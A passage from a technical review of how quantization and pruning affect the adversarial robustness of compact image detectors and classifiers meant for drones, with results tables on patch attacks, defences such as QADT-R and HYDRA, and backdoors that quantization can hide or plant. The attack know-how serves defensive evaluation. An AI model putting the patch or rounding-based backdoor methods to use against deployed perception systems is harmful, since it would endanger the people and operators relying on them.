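| Inception v3, ImageNet | LAVAN | 89.1 | 60.1 | 55.3 | 50.7 |
| ResNet-34, ImageNet | DPR | 83.5 | 59.3 | 55.8 | 49.9 |

The first row is the source of the group's headline finding that patches succeed more than 70 percent of the time even at 2 bits. These patches covered 6 by 6 pixels, or 3.5 percent of the image. Moving one by 18 pixels in each direction or rotating it by 30 degrees lowered its success rate at 8 bits by less than 3 percentage points. Patches also transferred between architectures. In *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique, 2025), a patch made on a 32-bit ResNet-20 fooled an 8-bit ResNet-56 on 79.6 percent of images.

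The other rows show smaller effects. On ImageNet, going from 32 to 8 bits lowered the patches' success rate by 24 to 29 points, but these were all transfer attacks. An attacker who recovers the drone can optimize a patch on the quantized network itself, and that patch should succeed more often than these figures suggest.

It is less clear why transfer at 8 bits was so much worse here than for the brain-signal classifiers, but the 32-bit and 8-bit networks had probably diverged in training. For a patch, the cosine similarity between their gradients was only 0.28 in the 2024 study, where 1 means the same direction. Rehman and Shafique measured at least 0.996 between FP32 and simulated INT8. Rounding to 8 bits would not produce a gap that large on its own.

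One result in the 2025 paper also looks like gradient masking. Under a 20-step PGD attack with a perturbation budget of about 8/255, an undefended full-precision classifier kept 3.2 percent accuracy, the PTQ version kept 8.3 percent, and the QAT version kept 52.6 percent. Guesmi and colleagues take this as evidence that quantization resists small perturbations. But the undefended ResNet-18 and MobileNet-V2 in the distillation experiments described earlier had zero accuracy under AutoAttack, and training with rounding doesn't normally make a network robust by itself. An attack transferred from a surrogate model would show how much of the 52.6 percent reflects real robustness.

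### Defences that train across bit widths

Ordinary training on patches works less well when the bit width changes. The 2025 paper reports that a patch-trained QAT classifier let a familiar kind of patch succeed on 40.6 percent of images, but a patch made at 4 bits, which it hadn't seen in training, succeeded on 71.4 percent. The paper's defence, QADT-R, tries to close this gap with three additions to training:

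- It makes patches inside quantized networks, at several bit widths, and pastes them into the training images.
- It picks a new bit width at random for each training step, from 32, 8, 5, 4 and 2 bits.
- It adds random noise to the gradients, which is meant to stop the network from relying on patterns an attacker could follow.

The defence adds work only during training, so it adds no time per frame. At 8 bits on CIFAR-10, LAVAN patches succeeded on 24.2 percent of images with the defence and 46.7 percent with ordinary patch training. For patches unlike those in the training set, the rates were 26.7 percent with the defence and 73.7 percent with ordinary patch training. Results on ImageNet were similar. Clean accuracy at 8 bits fell from 87.8 to 84.3 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 82.8 to 81.3 percent on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 drop is larger than the under 2 percent that Guesmi and colleagues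 claim.

These are large gains, but the paper's tables are not consistent with each other. In the main results for CIFAR-10, patches succeed less often as the number of bits falls, from 28.5 percent at 32 bits to 19.3 at 2 bits. In the experiment that removes one component at a time, patch success against the complete method instead rises from 24.8 to 31.3 percent as the number of bits falls. Guesmi and colleagues also write that robustness drops most without the gradient noise, but in their results removing it matters least. At 8 bits, success rises from 26.5 to 29.4 percent without the noise, to 31.9 with a fixed bit width and to 36.8 without the quantized patches. Making the patches in the quantized network seems to help most, which makes sense because it brings training closer to what the deployed network will face.

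TriQDef, the group's 2026 successor, goes after transfer directly. It trains one set of weights to run at several bit widths and penalizes similarity between them:

$$L = L_{\text{clean}} + L_{\text{patch}} + 0.8\,L_{\text{features}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{gradients}}.$$

The first two terms are the ordinary losses on clean and patched images. The third grows when the network's internal features have similar edges and textures at different bit widths, and the fourth grows when its gradients do. Keeping both of these terms small should make a patch made at one bit width fail at another. At 5 bits on CIFAR-10, LAVAN succeeded on 30.2 percent of images against a network trained with this loss, compared with 46.7 percent against one trained with patch training.

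This is a strange fit for drones, because a captured drone carries the network at the same bit width the operator uses, so the attacker doesn't need to transfer a patch from another bit width. TriQDef may still help, because it also trains on patches, but its tables of results for the defence leave out 8 bits, the width that matters most on a Jetson. The tables also give the same figures for ordinary patch training on ImageNet, 53.4 at 32 bits and 37.1 at 2 bits, as both the patch's success rate on ResNet-34 and the robust accuracy of ResNet-50. At least one label is probably wrong, so the comparison with other defences needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

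None of this work covers detectors. Searches found no direct tests of adversarial patches on INT8 detectors, but they were too few to rule out that such tests exist. A patch made on the FP32 version of a detector will probably also work on an INT8 export, since both come from the same weights. It may even work better if quantization has already lowered the confidence of a true box, because a smaller further drop would put the box below the threshold.

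### INT8 detectors under noise and blur

There is good evidence that quantization can weaken compact detectors in ordinary conditions. In *Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection*, Karimov, Imani and Kazakov (2025) converted all five sizes of YOLO12 with TensorRT and tested them on a desktop graphics card, the RTX 2070, using COCO photographs with added noise, blur and other defects. The table gives clean accuracy as mAP50-95 and the share of it that each model lost.

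| Model | Clean accuracy | Lost to low noise | Lost to medium noise | Lost to medium blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO12n, FP32 | 40.5 | 24.5% | 59.3% | 13.1% |
| YOLO12n, INT8 | 33.3 | 29.4% | 60.6% | 13.2% |
| YOLO12s, FP32 | 47.6 | 18.5% | 47.1% | 12.4% |
| YOLO12s, INT8 | 41.1 | 23.6% | 47.7% | 11.5% |
| YOLO12x, FP32 | 55.1 | 11.1% | 27.2% | 11.9% |
| YOLO12x, INT8 | 52.0 | 12.5% | 34.7% | 15.1% |

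The small models' largest loss from quantization appeared on clean images, where INT8 lowered the nano model's score by 7.2 points and the extra-large model's by 3.1. Low noise then hurt the INT8 models somewhat more than the FP32 models, while blur affected the two small models about as much at FP32 as at INT8. With the losses combined, the nano model scored about 30.6 under low noise at FP32 and 23.5 at INT8.

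These figures show that a compact detector has less accuracy to spare after conversion, and that model size matters here too. They don't measure adversarial robustness, because random noise is a much weaker test than an attack designed to make the detector fail.

Karimov and colleagues tried to fix the problem by replacing the 1,000 clean calibration images with a set of 1,000 in which half had noise, blur or other defects, hoping that the scales would suit degraded images better. This made almost no difference for the nano and small models. Under low noise, the nano model lost 29.3 percent with the mixed set and 29.4 percent with the clean one, while the small model lost 23.6 percent with both. The small model's clean accuracy was also identical to four decimal places, which suggests that the scales barely changed. This isn't very surprising, since calibration only sets the ranges and doesn't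 train the network to recognize noisy objects.

The new calibration left the extra-large model's accuracy under low noise unchanged, at about 45.5 when calculated from its clean accuracy and percentage loss. The loss fell from 12.5 to 9.6 percent, but clean accuracy also fell, from 52.0 to 50.3. Under medium noise, the same calculation gives an improvement from about 34.0 to 36.2. Under low noise, the medium-sized model got worse and the large one got better, with no obvious pattern.

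A simpler option is to use FP16. In the same tests, FP16 lost almost no accuracy on clean or degraded images, and on that graphics card it was faster than INT8 at every size. In Ultralytics' measurements of YOLO26n on a Jetson Orin Nano Super, INT8 was faster, but it saved only 0.77 milliseconds per image over FP16. For most drones, that would not be worth losing 7 points of accuracy. YOLO26 may lose less than YOLO12 did, or QAT may recover some of the loss, so developers should measure both formats on their own model.

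A quantized network can also be repaired afterwards. In *Recti-Q*, Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin (2026) stored the weights of image classifiers in 4 bits, then trained a small correction to the final layer and left the other layers unchanged. For DeiT-s, a transformer-based classifier, 4-bit weights reduced accuracy by less than a point on clean ImageNet photographs but by 5.6 points on photographs with severely altered contrast. The correction recovered 2.7 of those 5.6 points. On each of three kinds of noise, 4-bit weights reduced accuracy by about 4 points, and the correction recovered less than half a point.

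ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, so it is closer in design to YOLO. The same conversion lowered its accuracy under one kind of noise by only 0.15 points, but its file shrank only from 97.8 to 91.0 MB, so the software must have left most of its weights in their original format. The result therefore doesn't show that convolutional networks tolerate 4-bit weights.

### Testing the exported file

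In July 2026, Behbahani, Javanmardi and colleagues reported a failed INT8 export in *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection*. They had trained YOLOv8n, a compact detector, to recognize rubbish for a smart bin, and exported it with the standard Ultralytics tool and 31 calibration images. The file shrank from 12.3 to 3.4 MB, but the INT8 model ran more slowly than the FP32 version and detected nothing. Every class score was zero, though the model still output box coordinates at all 8,400 positions. They did not find the cause. They ran the test on four threads of a workstation processor, so the timing is weak evidence of its speed on a Jetson.

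The cause may be a single quantization scale shared by box coordinates and class scores. YOLOv8 exports normally put both in the same output array, although coordinates run up to about 640 pixels and scores run from 0 to 1. If the software chose one 8-bit scale for the whole array, the step would be about 640/255, or 2.5. Any value below 1.25 would then round to zero, including every class score, while the coordinates would be off by only a pixel or so. This matches the symptoms, but only inspecting the file could confirm it.

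A detector that finds nothing is easy to notice if somebody runs the exported file. In a robustness test, every attempt to hide an object from it would appear to succeed, and every attempt to create a false detection would fail. Smaller faults of the same kind are more dangerous because the detector still seems to work. Karimov and colleagues may have encountered one, since their dynamically quantized models matched the FP32 versions to four decimal places in every clean test. Rounding the weights should have changed the results at least slightly, so perhaps the conversion didn't take effect.

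Speed also needs checking on the board. When Rehman and Shafique ran their networks on a Jetson Orin Nano, INT8 cut ShallowConvNet's processing time by 26 percent but made EEGNet take about twice as long, because TensorRT kept one of EEGNet's layers at FP32 and spent extra time converting data between FP32 and INT8. A detector slowed this way would have less time left in each frame to absorb a latency attack.

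The conversion can also hide deliberate tampering. A backdoor is a flaw planted in a network so that a particular trigger, such as a small sticker, makes it give a chosen wrong answer. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) tested five backdoor defences on two classifiers. One defence, Neural Cleanse, detected the backdoor in both FP32 networks but in neither INT8 version, although the backdoor still worked more than 99 percent of the time. The other four found nothing even at FP32, so the study is weak evidence about defences in general, but it is a good reason to scan the FP32 network before conversion as well as the converted file.

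Scanning only the original FP32 model can miss a backdoor, because quantization itself can plant one. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) describes an attack that does this by choosing whether individual weights round up or down. The attack works less well at 8 bits than at 4, because finer steps leave less room to move each weight. A developer who keeps the FP32 model can compare its weights with the quantized ones and look for rounding errors that are too large or too regular to be accidental.

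Attacking the exported file directly is awkward because a compiled TensorRT engine doesn't supply gradients. Rehman and Shafique instead generated attacks on a simulated INT8 network with straight-through gradients, ran the same inputs through the real engine on the Jetson, and compared the two predictions for each input. The predictions matched on about 97 to 98 percent of clean and attacked inputs for EEGNet and about 95 percent for ShallowConvNet. For a detector, the comparison would have to cover boxes and confidence scores at the threshold used in flight. It would also have to include attacks transferred from the FP32 version, in case gradient masking in the simulation weakens the attacks generated on it.

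## What pruning does to robustness

If quantization doesn't make a detector small or fast enough, the developer can also prune it, which means removing weights that seem to contribute little. Mild pruning barely changes how easily an attacker can fool an image classifier, but heavy pruning makes the classifier easier to fool, sometimes long before its accuracy on clean images drops.

### Which kind of pruning saves time

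Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero wherever they happen to be. Structured pruning removes whole filters, and with them the channels they produce. A convolution with C_in input channels, C_out output channels and filters of k by k pixels has

$$N = C_{\text{out}} \times C_{\text{in}} \times k^2$$

weights, and it uses each of them once at every position on the grid. With 128 channels in, 128 out and 3×3 filters, that is 147,456 weights, or about 236 million multiplications on a 40×40 grid. Halving the channels on both sides leaves 36,864 weights and 59 million multiplications, a quarter of each. The result is an ordinary, smaller convolution that any chip can run with less work.

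Zeroing three quarters of the weights in an array of 147,456, at scattered positions, leaves 36,864 nonzero weights but doesn't shrink the array. An ordinary GPU still multiplies by the zeros, so the network may run no faster, although its file compresses better. Semi-structured pruning is a compromise that removes weights in regular patterns. *Designing Object Detection Models for TinyML* (2025), a survey of detectors for very small devices, notes that such patterns help hardware work in parallel. Jetson Orin boards support one pattern, with two zeros in every four weights, but none of the robustness studies below tested it.

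Structured pruning is the usual choice for drones. *A Novel Compression Framework for YOLOv8* (2025) uses it for aerial detection on edge devices because it needs no special hardware, though it generally removes fewer weights than unstructured pruning can.

Even structured pruning doesn't guarantee a large gain in speed. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models*, Vora, Patwari and colleagues (2023) pruned half the filters from four classifiers. This should have cut the multiplications by about three quarters, but the pruned models ran only 9 to 15 percent faster on a server processor. The model files were the same size at 10 and 50 percent pruning, and the pruned ResNet-50 took up 95 MB, about what its original 24 million weights need at four bytes each. The software had therefore probably set the filters to zero without removing them. The timings came from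 a separately converted file, which may have had the same fault. A developer can check for this by counting the channels in the exported file.

### Pruning an ordinary network

The literature often mixes results for ordinary networks with results for adversarially trained ones, which are much more robust before pruning. Vora and colleagues studied ordinary networks and found that pruning had almost no effect on robustness. On CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs used in the earlier experiments, ResNet-50 scored 7.8 percent under a PGD attack before pruning and 8.3 percent with half its filters removed. MobileNet scored 7.4 percent before and 6.7 percent after. They concluded that developers can prune without compromising robustness.

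That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The PGD budget was 0.3, or about 77/255 if pixel values ran from 0 to 1, which is nearly ten times the usual 8/255. Under this attack, every network already scored below the 10 percent expected from guessing, so there was no robustness left for pruning to reduce. Each attack was also generated on the unpruned network and then transferred to the pruned one. The results are better evidence that such attacks transfer well, which means an attacker with a public detector can probably fool a pruned copy of it too.

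Merkle, Samsinger and Schöttle (2021), in *Pruning in the Face of Adversaries*, attacked the pruned networks directly. The table shows their percent accuracy results for an ordinary ResNet-18 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They removed the smallest individual weights in stages, retraining after each. At 4× compression, a quarter of the weights remain.

| Compression | Clean | 70 pixels changed by any amount | PGD, 0.5/255 | PGD, 1/255 |
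|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 47.7 | 55.2 | 34.8 |
| 2× | 86.2 | 48.4 | 56.9 | 37.7 |
| 4× | 86.6 | 46.2 | 56.3 | 34.7 |
| 8× | 86.8 | 38.7 | 52.4 | 25.8 |
| 16× | 86.0 | 25.1 | 42.8 | 15.8 |

Robust accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly up to 4× compression. At 16×, clean accuracy was still slightly higher than before compression, but accuracy under the strongest PGD attack had more than halved. The 70-pixel attack is the most similar of these to a printed patch, though its pixels don't have to be adjacent.

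Removing whole filters lowered clean accuracy sooner, from 85.8 to 76.9 percent at 16× pruning when each layer lost the same share, so a test on clean images would at least reveal the damage. Merkle and colleagues found that filter pruning often made the network more robust to a third attack, which limits the total change to the image, but they could not explain why.

These budgets are very small. At 8/255, an ordinary network usually has no robust accuracy even before pruning, so pruning mostly affects how small a perturbation can be and still fool it.

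### Why a robust network needs some of its small weights

The standard method, magnitude pruning, removes the weights closest to zero and retrains the rest. The rationale is that small weights have little effect, but a weight's effect also depends on the layers after it. A weight of 0.02 contributes 0.6 per unit of input if a later layer multiplies its output by 30, while a weight of 0.3 followed by a factor of 0.1 contributes 0.03. Magnitude pruning would still remove the first weight and keep the second.

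Mistakes like this matter more under attack. Suppose the right class leads the next one by a margin m on a clean image, an attack can reduce that lead by up to a, and pruning reduces it by e. The network stays correct if

$$m - e > 0 \ \text{ on the clean image}, \qquad m - a - e > 0 \ \text{ under attack}.$$

With m = 5, a = 4.5 and e = 1, the pruned network still classifies the clean image comfortably but fails under attack, so pruning can do damage that clean accuracy doesn't reveal. This example is simplified, because pruning can also change a.

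Adversarially trained networks also seem to have fewer weights that can be removed without harm. In *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019) found fewer near-zero weights in an adversarially trained VGG-16 classifier than in an ordinary one. When they pruned adversarially trained versions of ResNet-18 without retraining, accuracy fell to 10 percent in almost every case, on both clean and attacked images. Retraining recovered most of the lost accuracy.

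### Pruning during adversarial training

Ye and colleagues avoid one sudden cut by pruning and training together. Their method keeps two copies of the weights: θ, which learns from attacked images, and z, which always meets the pruning limit. Training minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big] + \frac{\rho}{2}\sum_l \big\|\theta_l - z_l + u_l\big\|^2,$$

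where l runs over the layers, ρ sets how strongly the copies pull together, and u records their past disagreement. Each round has three steps:

1. The software attacks a batch of images with PGD and updates θ to lower this total.
2. It adds u to θ, keeps the largest filters in each layer, sets the others to zero, and stores the result as z.
3. It adds the remaining difference between θ and z to u, which strengthens the pull wherever the copies still disagree.

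By the end, the two copies should nearly match, so the final cut changes little. The table compares ResNets pruned from full width with networks of the same size adversarially trained from scratch. Each cell gives CIFAR-10 accuracy on clean images and under a ten-step PGD attack at 8/255. The parameter counts are estimates based on network width.

| Filters per layer | Parameters (approx.) | AT from scratch | Pruned from full width |
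|---|---|---|---|
| Full ResNet-18 | 11 million | 82.71 / 49.31 | – |
| 1/2 | 2.8 million | 77.26 / 47.28 | 81.83 / 48.00 |
| 1/4 | 0.7 million | 77.35 / 44.99 | 78.85 / 47.19 |
| 1/8 | 0.17 million | 71.16 / 42.45 | 71.80 / 42.86 |
| 1/16 | 0.04 million | 57.16 / 34.40 | 64.17 / 37.99 |

Removing half the filters lowered robust accuracy by 1.3 points and clean accuracy by 0.9 points, and left a regular network that should run faster on any chip. Pruning after adversarial training and then retraining gave 46.4 percent accuracy under attack at half width, 1.6 points lower than pruning and adversarial training done together.

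Ye and colleagues call pruning essential for small robust networks, but their results support this for their tiniest networks and not for ones the size of a compact detector. For example, a digit classifier with two and four filters in its two convolutional layers learned nothing from adversarial training from scratch, while pruning a network four times as wide to the same size gave 89.4 percent accuracy under attack. At 2.8 million parameters, slightly more than YOLO26n has, pruning beat training from scratch by only 0.7 points under attack. The larger gain of 4.6 points on clean images may partly reflect a poor baseline run, since the half-width network trained from scratch did no better on clean images than the quarter-width one.

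### Choosing weights by their effect under attack

Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *HYDRA*, changed the rule for choosing weights. Their method looks for a mask m of zeros and ones that keeps at most k weights and gives the lowest loss on attacked images:

$$\min_{m}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_{\theta\odot m}(x+\delta),y\big)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|m\|_0 \le k.$$

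Trying every mask is impossible, so HYDRA gives each weight an importance score. The forward pass uses only the k highest-scoring weights, but the backward pass updates all the scores, so a dropped weight can return. After 20 epochs, HYDRA fixes the mask and retrains the remaining weights on attacked images.

The table gives VGG-16's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, followed by its accuracy under PGD at 8/255. Before pruning, these were 82.7% and 51.9%.

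| Method | 90% removed | 95% removed | 99% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network trained from scratch | 74.7 / 45.6 | 71.5 / 42.3 | 34.4 / 24.6 |
| Magnitude pruning | 78.8 / 47.7 | 76.7 / 45.2 | 63.2 / 34.1 |
| HYDRA | 80.5 / 49.5 | 78.9 / 48.7 | 73.2 / 41.7 |

HYDRA kept some small weights and dropped some larger ones, which supports the argument that size alone is a poor guide to what to prune. Size was still a good starting point, and HYDRA sets each initial score in proportion to its weight. When Sehwag and colleagues used random initial scores instead, robust accuracy at 90 percent pruning fell to about 45 percent, below that of plain magnitude pruning.

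Another experiment started with an ordinary VGG-16 that had zero accuracy under attack and removed half its weights, using the loss on attacked images to choose which ones. With the remaining weights unchanged, accuracy under attack rose to 43.5 percent. Choosing which weights to remove can apparently provide much of the robustness that adversarial training does.

Pruning with HYDRA reduced robustness more on the harder images of ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, removing 95 percent of ResNet-50's weights lowered clean accuracy from 60.2 to 47.1 percent and robust accuracy from 32.0 to 21.4 percent, with an attack budget of 4/255. The same cut lowered VGG-16's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only about 3 points. Detecting 80 kinds of object in cluttered scenes is probably closer to the ImageNet task.

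HYDRA also did much worse when pruning whole filters than when pruning individual weights. Removing half of VGG-16's filters with HYDRA lowered robust accuracy from about 51 percent to 38.0 percent, while magnitude pruning lowered it to 34.7 percent. Ye and colleagues lost far less on ResNet-18, but the networks and training methods differ, so the cause is unclear. A developer who prunes for speed can't assume that results for individual weights apply to filters.

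### Adversarial pruning under a common test

By 2024 at least 26 methods existed for pruning a network while preserving its robustness, but their published scores were hard to compare. In *Adversarial Pruning*, Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024) found that only nine had been evaluated with AutoAttack, the four-attack test described earlier. They used the available code to produce 168 pruned classifiers and ran AutoAttack on all of them at 8/255.

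Where the original papers had reported only PGD results, the new AutoAttack scores were 1.7 to 6.4 points lower. For ResNet-18 with 90 percent of its weights removed, the TwinRep method fell from 49.3 to 42.9 percent and RobustBird from 49.1 to 43.4. Ye and colleagues had reported 47.0 percent for their method with 93.75 percent of weights removed, but it scored 43.7 in the new tests with only 90 percent removed. Retraining the networks may explain some of the drop, but much of it is probably because AutoAttack is a stronger test.

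The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with individual weights removed.

| Method | Unpruned | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude, same share in every layer | – | 39.7 | 37.6 | 30.0 |
| Magnitude, share varies by layer | – | 42.2 | 39.9 | 37.0 |
| Ye and colleagues | 44.4 | 43.7 | 42.6 | 37.2 |
| HYDRA | 46.9 | 43.3 | 42.5 | 38.8 |
| HARP | 49.5 | 45.4 | 45.7 | 45.5 |
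| FlyingBird | – | 46.5 | 46.1 | 42.0 |

HYDRA and HARP had already lost about 4 points at 90 percent pruning, the lowest level tested for individual weights. Most methods changed little between 90 and 95 percent, then fell by 4 points or more at 99 percent, but HARP had almost no further loss.

Piras and colleagues attribute the lead of HARP and FlyingBird to varying the share of weights removed from each layer. The first layer of this ResNet-18 has only 1,728 weights, so removing 99 percent from every layer leaves it with 17 weights for 64 filters. Most of those filters are then empty, and later layers can't recover what they would have detected. Letting the share vary by layer improved magnitude pruning by 7 points at 99 percent, enough to match or beat several more complicated methods.

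Filter pruning, which removes whole filters, can also preserve most of a network's robustness. TwinRep scored 45.6 percent at 50 percent sparsity and 44.3 percent at 90 percent, while Ye and colleagues' method fell from 42.7 to 37.3 percent. Newer work has produced small, mixed changes. *S2AP* (2025) raised one existing method's robust accuracy on ResNet-18 from 34.4 to 34.9 percent at 90 percent sparsity but lowered it from 32.7 to 31.1 percent at 99 percent sparsity.

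### How concentrating weight in a few filters helps an attacker

Developers often prepare a network for filter pruning by training it to rely on a few strong filters, so that removing the weak ones reduces accuracy only slightly. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) shows that this training can make attacks stronger. Suppose the squared weights in a layer add up to 64. Spreading them evenly over 64 filters gives each filter a length of 1, while concentrating them evenly in 16 gives each a length of 2, so a perturbation of the same size that matches one of those 16 filters produces twice the response.

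The experiments support this for several classifiers. Robust accuracy fell as the networks became more compressible, and the relative effect was about the same with or without adversarial training. The weakness persisted when Barsbey and colleagues trained a new final layer for a different dataset, so anyone building on a public pruned backbone may inherit it. Concentrated networks were also more vulnerable to universal perturbations, which are single changes that work on many images. This matters in the field because an attacker usually has to prepare a pattern before the drone arrives, though these tests used digital changes rather than printed patches.

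Even at high pruning ratios, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 that was also trained for compressibility kept more accuracy than one that was not, but it never matched the accuracy the other network had before pruning. Barsbey and colleagues reduced the damage by keeping the strongest filters similar in size and letting the pruning ratio vary by layer. They also found that retraining after pruning can reduce robustness much faster than clean accuracy, so developers should repeat the attack tests after the last round of training.

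### Pruned detectors in bad conditions

For detectors, the best evidence concerns image distortions. In *Robustness in Compressed Neural Networks for Object Detection*, Cygert and Czyżewski (2021) pruned Faster R-CNN while training it on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes. Faster R-CNN is much larger than the detectors a drone would carry. The table gives mean average precision for models trained with extra noise, blur and colour changes.

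| Model | Clean | Noise | Blur | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 36.7 | 19.4 | 12.6 | 25.8 |
| 50% of filters removed | 35.2 | 15.4 | 12.2 | 24.3 |
| 70% of filters removed | 32.4 | 10.3 | 11.3 | 22.1 |
| 95% of weights removed | 32.6 | 6.4 | 11.2 | 22.6 |

Removing 70 percent of the filters lowered the clean score by about 12 percent and the score under noise by 47 percent. The extra training images mattered more than pruning did. Without them, even the unpruned detector scored 15.2 in simulated bad weather and zero under noise.

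Pruning also hurt some classes far more than others. Removing 70 percent of the filters lowered average precision from 57.7 to 55.9 for cars but from 22.2 to 10.0 for trains, which are rare in the data. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss raised average precision for trains back to 18.4. A drone's most important target may well be rare in its training images too.

These distortions, like the noise used to test INT8 detectors, are not attacks, so a detector can handle them and still miss a vehicle carrying a patch. Brief searches covering 2025 and 2026 found no tests of pruned detectors against patches or bounded pixel changes, but such tests may exist.

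*Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested whether pruning could remove backdoors, which are planted flaws that a trigger activates, from YOLOv5 and two other detectors. The trigger's success rate fell below half only after pruning had severely damaged normal detection. When the backdoor was meant to make objects disappear, pruning raised its success rate, probably because a failing detector misses objects anyway.

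## Combining adversarial training, pruning and quantization

Adversarial training (AT), pruning and quantization all change the same weights, so a later step can undo part of what an earlier one achieved. In experiments on classifiers, the step that reduced robustness the most was a short round of retraining on ordinary images, which developers often run after compression to recover clean accuracy.

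### Hardening before or after compression

Thorsteinsson, Henriksen and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of the Influence of Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, compared the possible orders of adversarial training and compression for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They took an adversarially trained or ordinary network and either removed filters or applied post-training quantization (PTQ) to INT8. They then left the network alone or retrained it for three epochs on clean or attacked images. Each cell gives percent accuracy on clean images and then under attack at 8/255. The adversarially trained network scored 85.7 / 57.2 before compression.

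| Starting network | Compression | No retraining | Retrained on clean images | Retrained on attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | Filter pruning | 75.0 / 35.3 | 89.3 / 3.3 | 83.2 / 57.1 |
| Adversarially trained | INT8 | 85.6 / 58.1 | 90.8 / 4.0 | 84.3 / 57.2 |
| Ordinary | Filter pruning | 86.7 / 0.0 | 89.7 / 0.0 | 82.0 / 57.0 |
| Ordinary | INT8 | 88.2 / 0.1 | 90.8 / 0.0 | 84.2 / 60.0 |

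When adversarial training came first, INT8 conversion caused no measurable loss, while pruning lowered accuracy under attack by 22 points. In both cases, retraining on clean images then removed nearly all the remaining robustness. Clean accuracy rose to about 90 percent, so a developer who checked only that figure would have missed the loss of robustness.

Networks that were compressed first and then trained for three epochs on attacked images were about as robust as networks that were hardened first. The order therefore mattered little here, provided that the last round of training used attacked images. Compressing first was also faster, with about 10 minutes of adversarial retraining compared with 118 minutes for full adversarial training. However, retraining changes the weights and activations, so the developer has to either simulate rounding during training or quantize again afterwards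 with new ranges.

The scores look too high. Ye and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-18 reached only 49.3 percent under a ten-step PGD attack at the same perturbation budget. In Thorsteinsson and colleagues' larger experiments, which used the stronger AutoAttack, a Wide ResNet given full adversarial training scored 3.1 percent on CIFAR-100, while a pruned one given three epochs of adversarial retraining scored 11.9 percent. The full training run was probably too short. That weakens their claim that brief adversarial retraining can match full adversarial training, but it can't explain the fall from 57 to 3 percent after clean retraining.

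Barsbey and colleagues saw robustness fall during retraining after pruning, even when they retrained on attacked images. Attacked images are clearly the better choice for the last round, but they aren't guaranteed to restore robustness.

Findings on quantization also differ. *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Weight-quantized Neural Networks* (2020) reports that adversarially trained networks are especially vulnerable to rounding errors in the weights. The INT8 results above show no such problem, but it may appear at lower precision. With quantization-aware training (QAT) at 4 bits, Thorsteinsson and colleagues' hardened ResNet-18 held up fairly well, while a small eight-layer network on a different dataset failed completely. Small hardened networks may therefore need more than 4 bits.

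### Why pruning and rounding errors need not add

Suppose pruning changes a layer's output by p and rounding changes it by r. The size of the combined error is

$$\|p+r\|^2 = \|p\|^2 + \|r\|^2 + 2\,p\cdot r.$$

The last term is positive when the two errors push the output in the same direction and negative when they partly cancel. Suppose an attack leaves the correct class ahead by 0.7. Pruning alone reduces this lead by 0.6 and rounding alone reduces it by 0.4, so the network would pass a separate test of each step. Together they reduce it by 1.0, and the network misclassifies the image.

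The errors from pruning and quantization can also overlap. If the largest weight in a layer is 1.27, the INT8 step is 0.01, so a weight of 0.004 rounds to zero. Pruning that weight first adds no further error.

Pruning can also change how quantization rounds the remaining values. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Prune-then-Quantize or Quantize-then-Prune?*, call the resulting extra error "interference". It arises when pruning removes only part of a group of values that share one quantization scale, because the scale then has to suit a different set of values. Removing the whole group avoids it. TensorRT normally gives each filter's weights their own scale, so removing whole filters should cause little interference in the weights. However, a layer's activations usually share one scale, and pruning an earlier layer can shift their range.

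Kim and colleagues recommend applying the gentler compression step first and the harsher one last. With 5 percent of a language model's weights pruned, the order of pruning and quantization made almost no difference at 8 bits. At 4 bits, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was about 50 higher when quantization came first. The same rule held for image classifiers, including ResNet-18 on ImageNet.

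For a drone, INT8 quantization usually degrades the model less than removing half the filters, so the rule would favour quantizing first. This order is awkward in practice because retraining after pruning normally uses floating-point weights. Kim and colleagues also measured only clean performance. In the table above, the choice of retraining images changed robust accuracy by more than 50 points, so a developer should probably choose those images before deciding on the order.

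### Training for compression and robustness together

Joint training keeps one step from undoing another by applying them all at once. Ye and colleagues' method of pruning during adversarial training, described earlier, is one example.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Categorical-Parallel Adversarial Defense for Perception Models on Single-Board Embedded Unmanned Vehicles*, combined adversarial training with quantization in a framework called Ca-PAT. Its alternating-direction optimizer belongs to the same family as Ye and colleagues' method. When applied to quantization, such a method pulls the weights toward values that the compressed format allows, so the final rounding should change little.

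The results are mixed. An undefended model scored 32.5 on clean images and 1.0 under 100 PGD steps. Ca-PAT scored 22.3 and 17.1, while the TRADES variant of AT scored 23.1 and 9.4. Under a combination of three attacks, TRADES was slightly ahead, at 17.3 against 16.8. Its higher score against the combination than against PGD alone is odd, because the combination includes a stronger form of PGD, so Ca-PAT's lead under PGD deserves some caution. The model was a Wide ResNet on an RTX 3090 graphics card, a very different setup from a compact INT8 detector on a Jetson.

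Xu and Singh (2025), in *Compression Aware Certified Training*, went further and trained networks whose robustness they could prove after compression. Their method, CACTUS, trains on a set C of versions of the same network:

$$L = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\Big[\lambda\,L_{\text{clean}}(c) + (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{cert}}(c)\Big].$$

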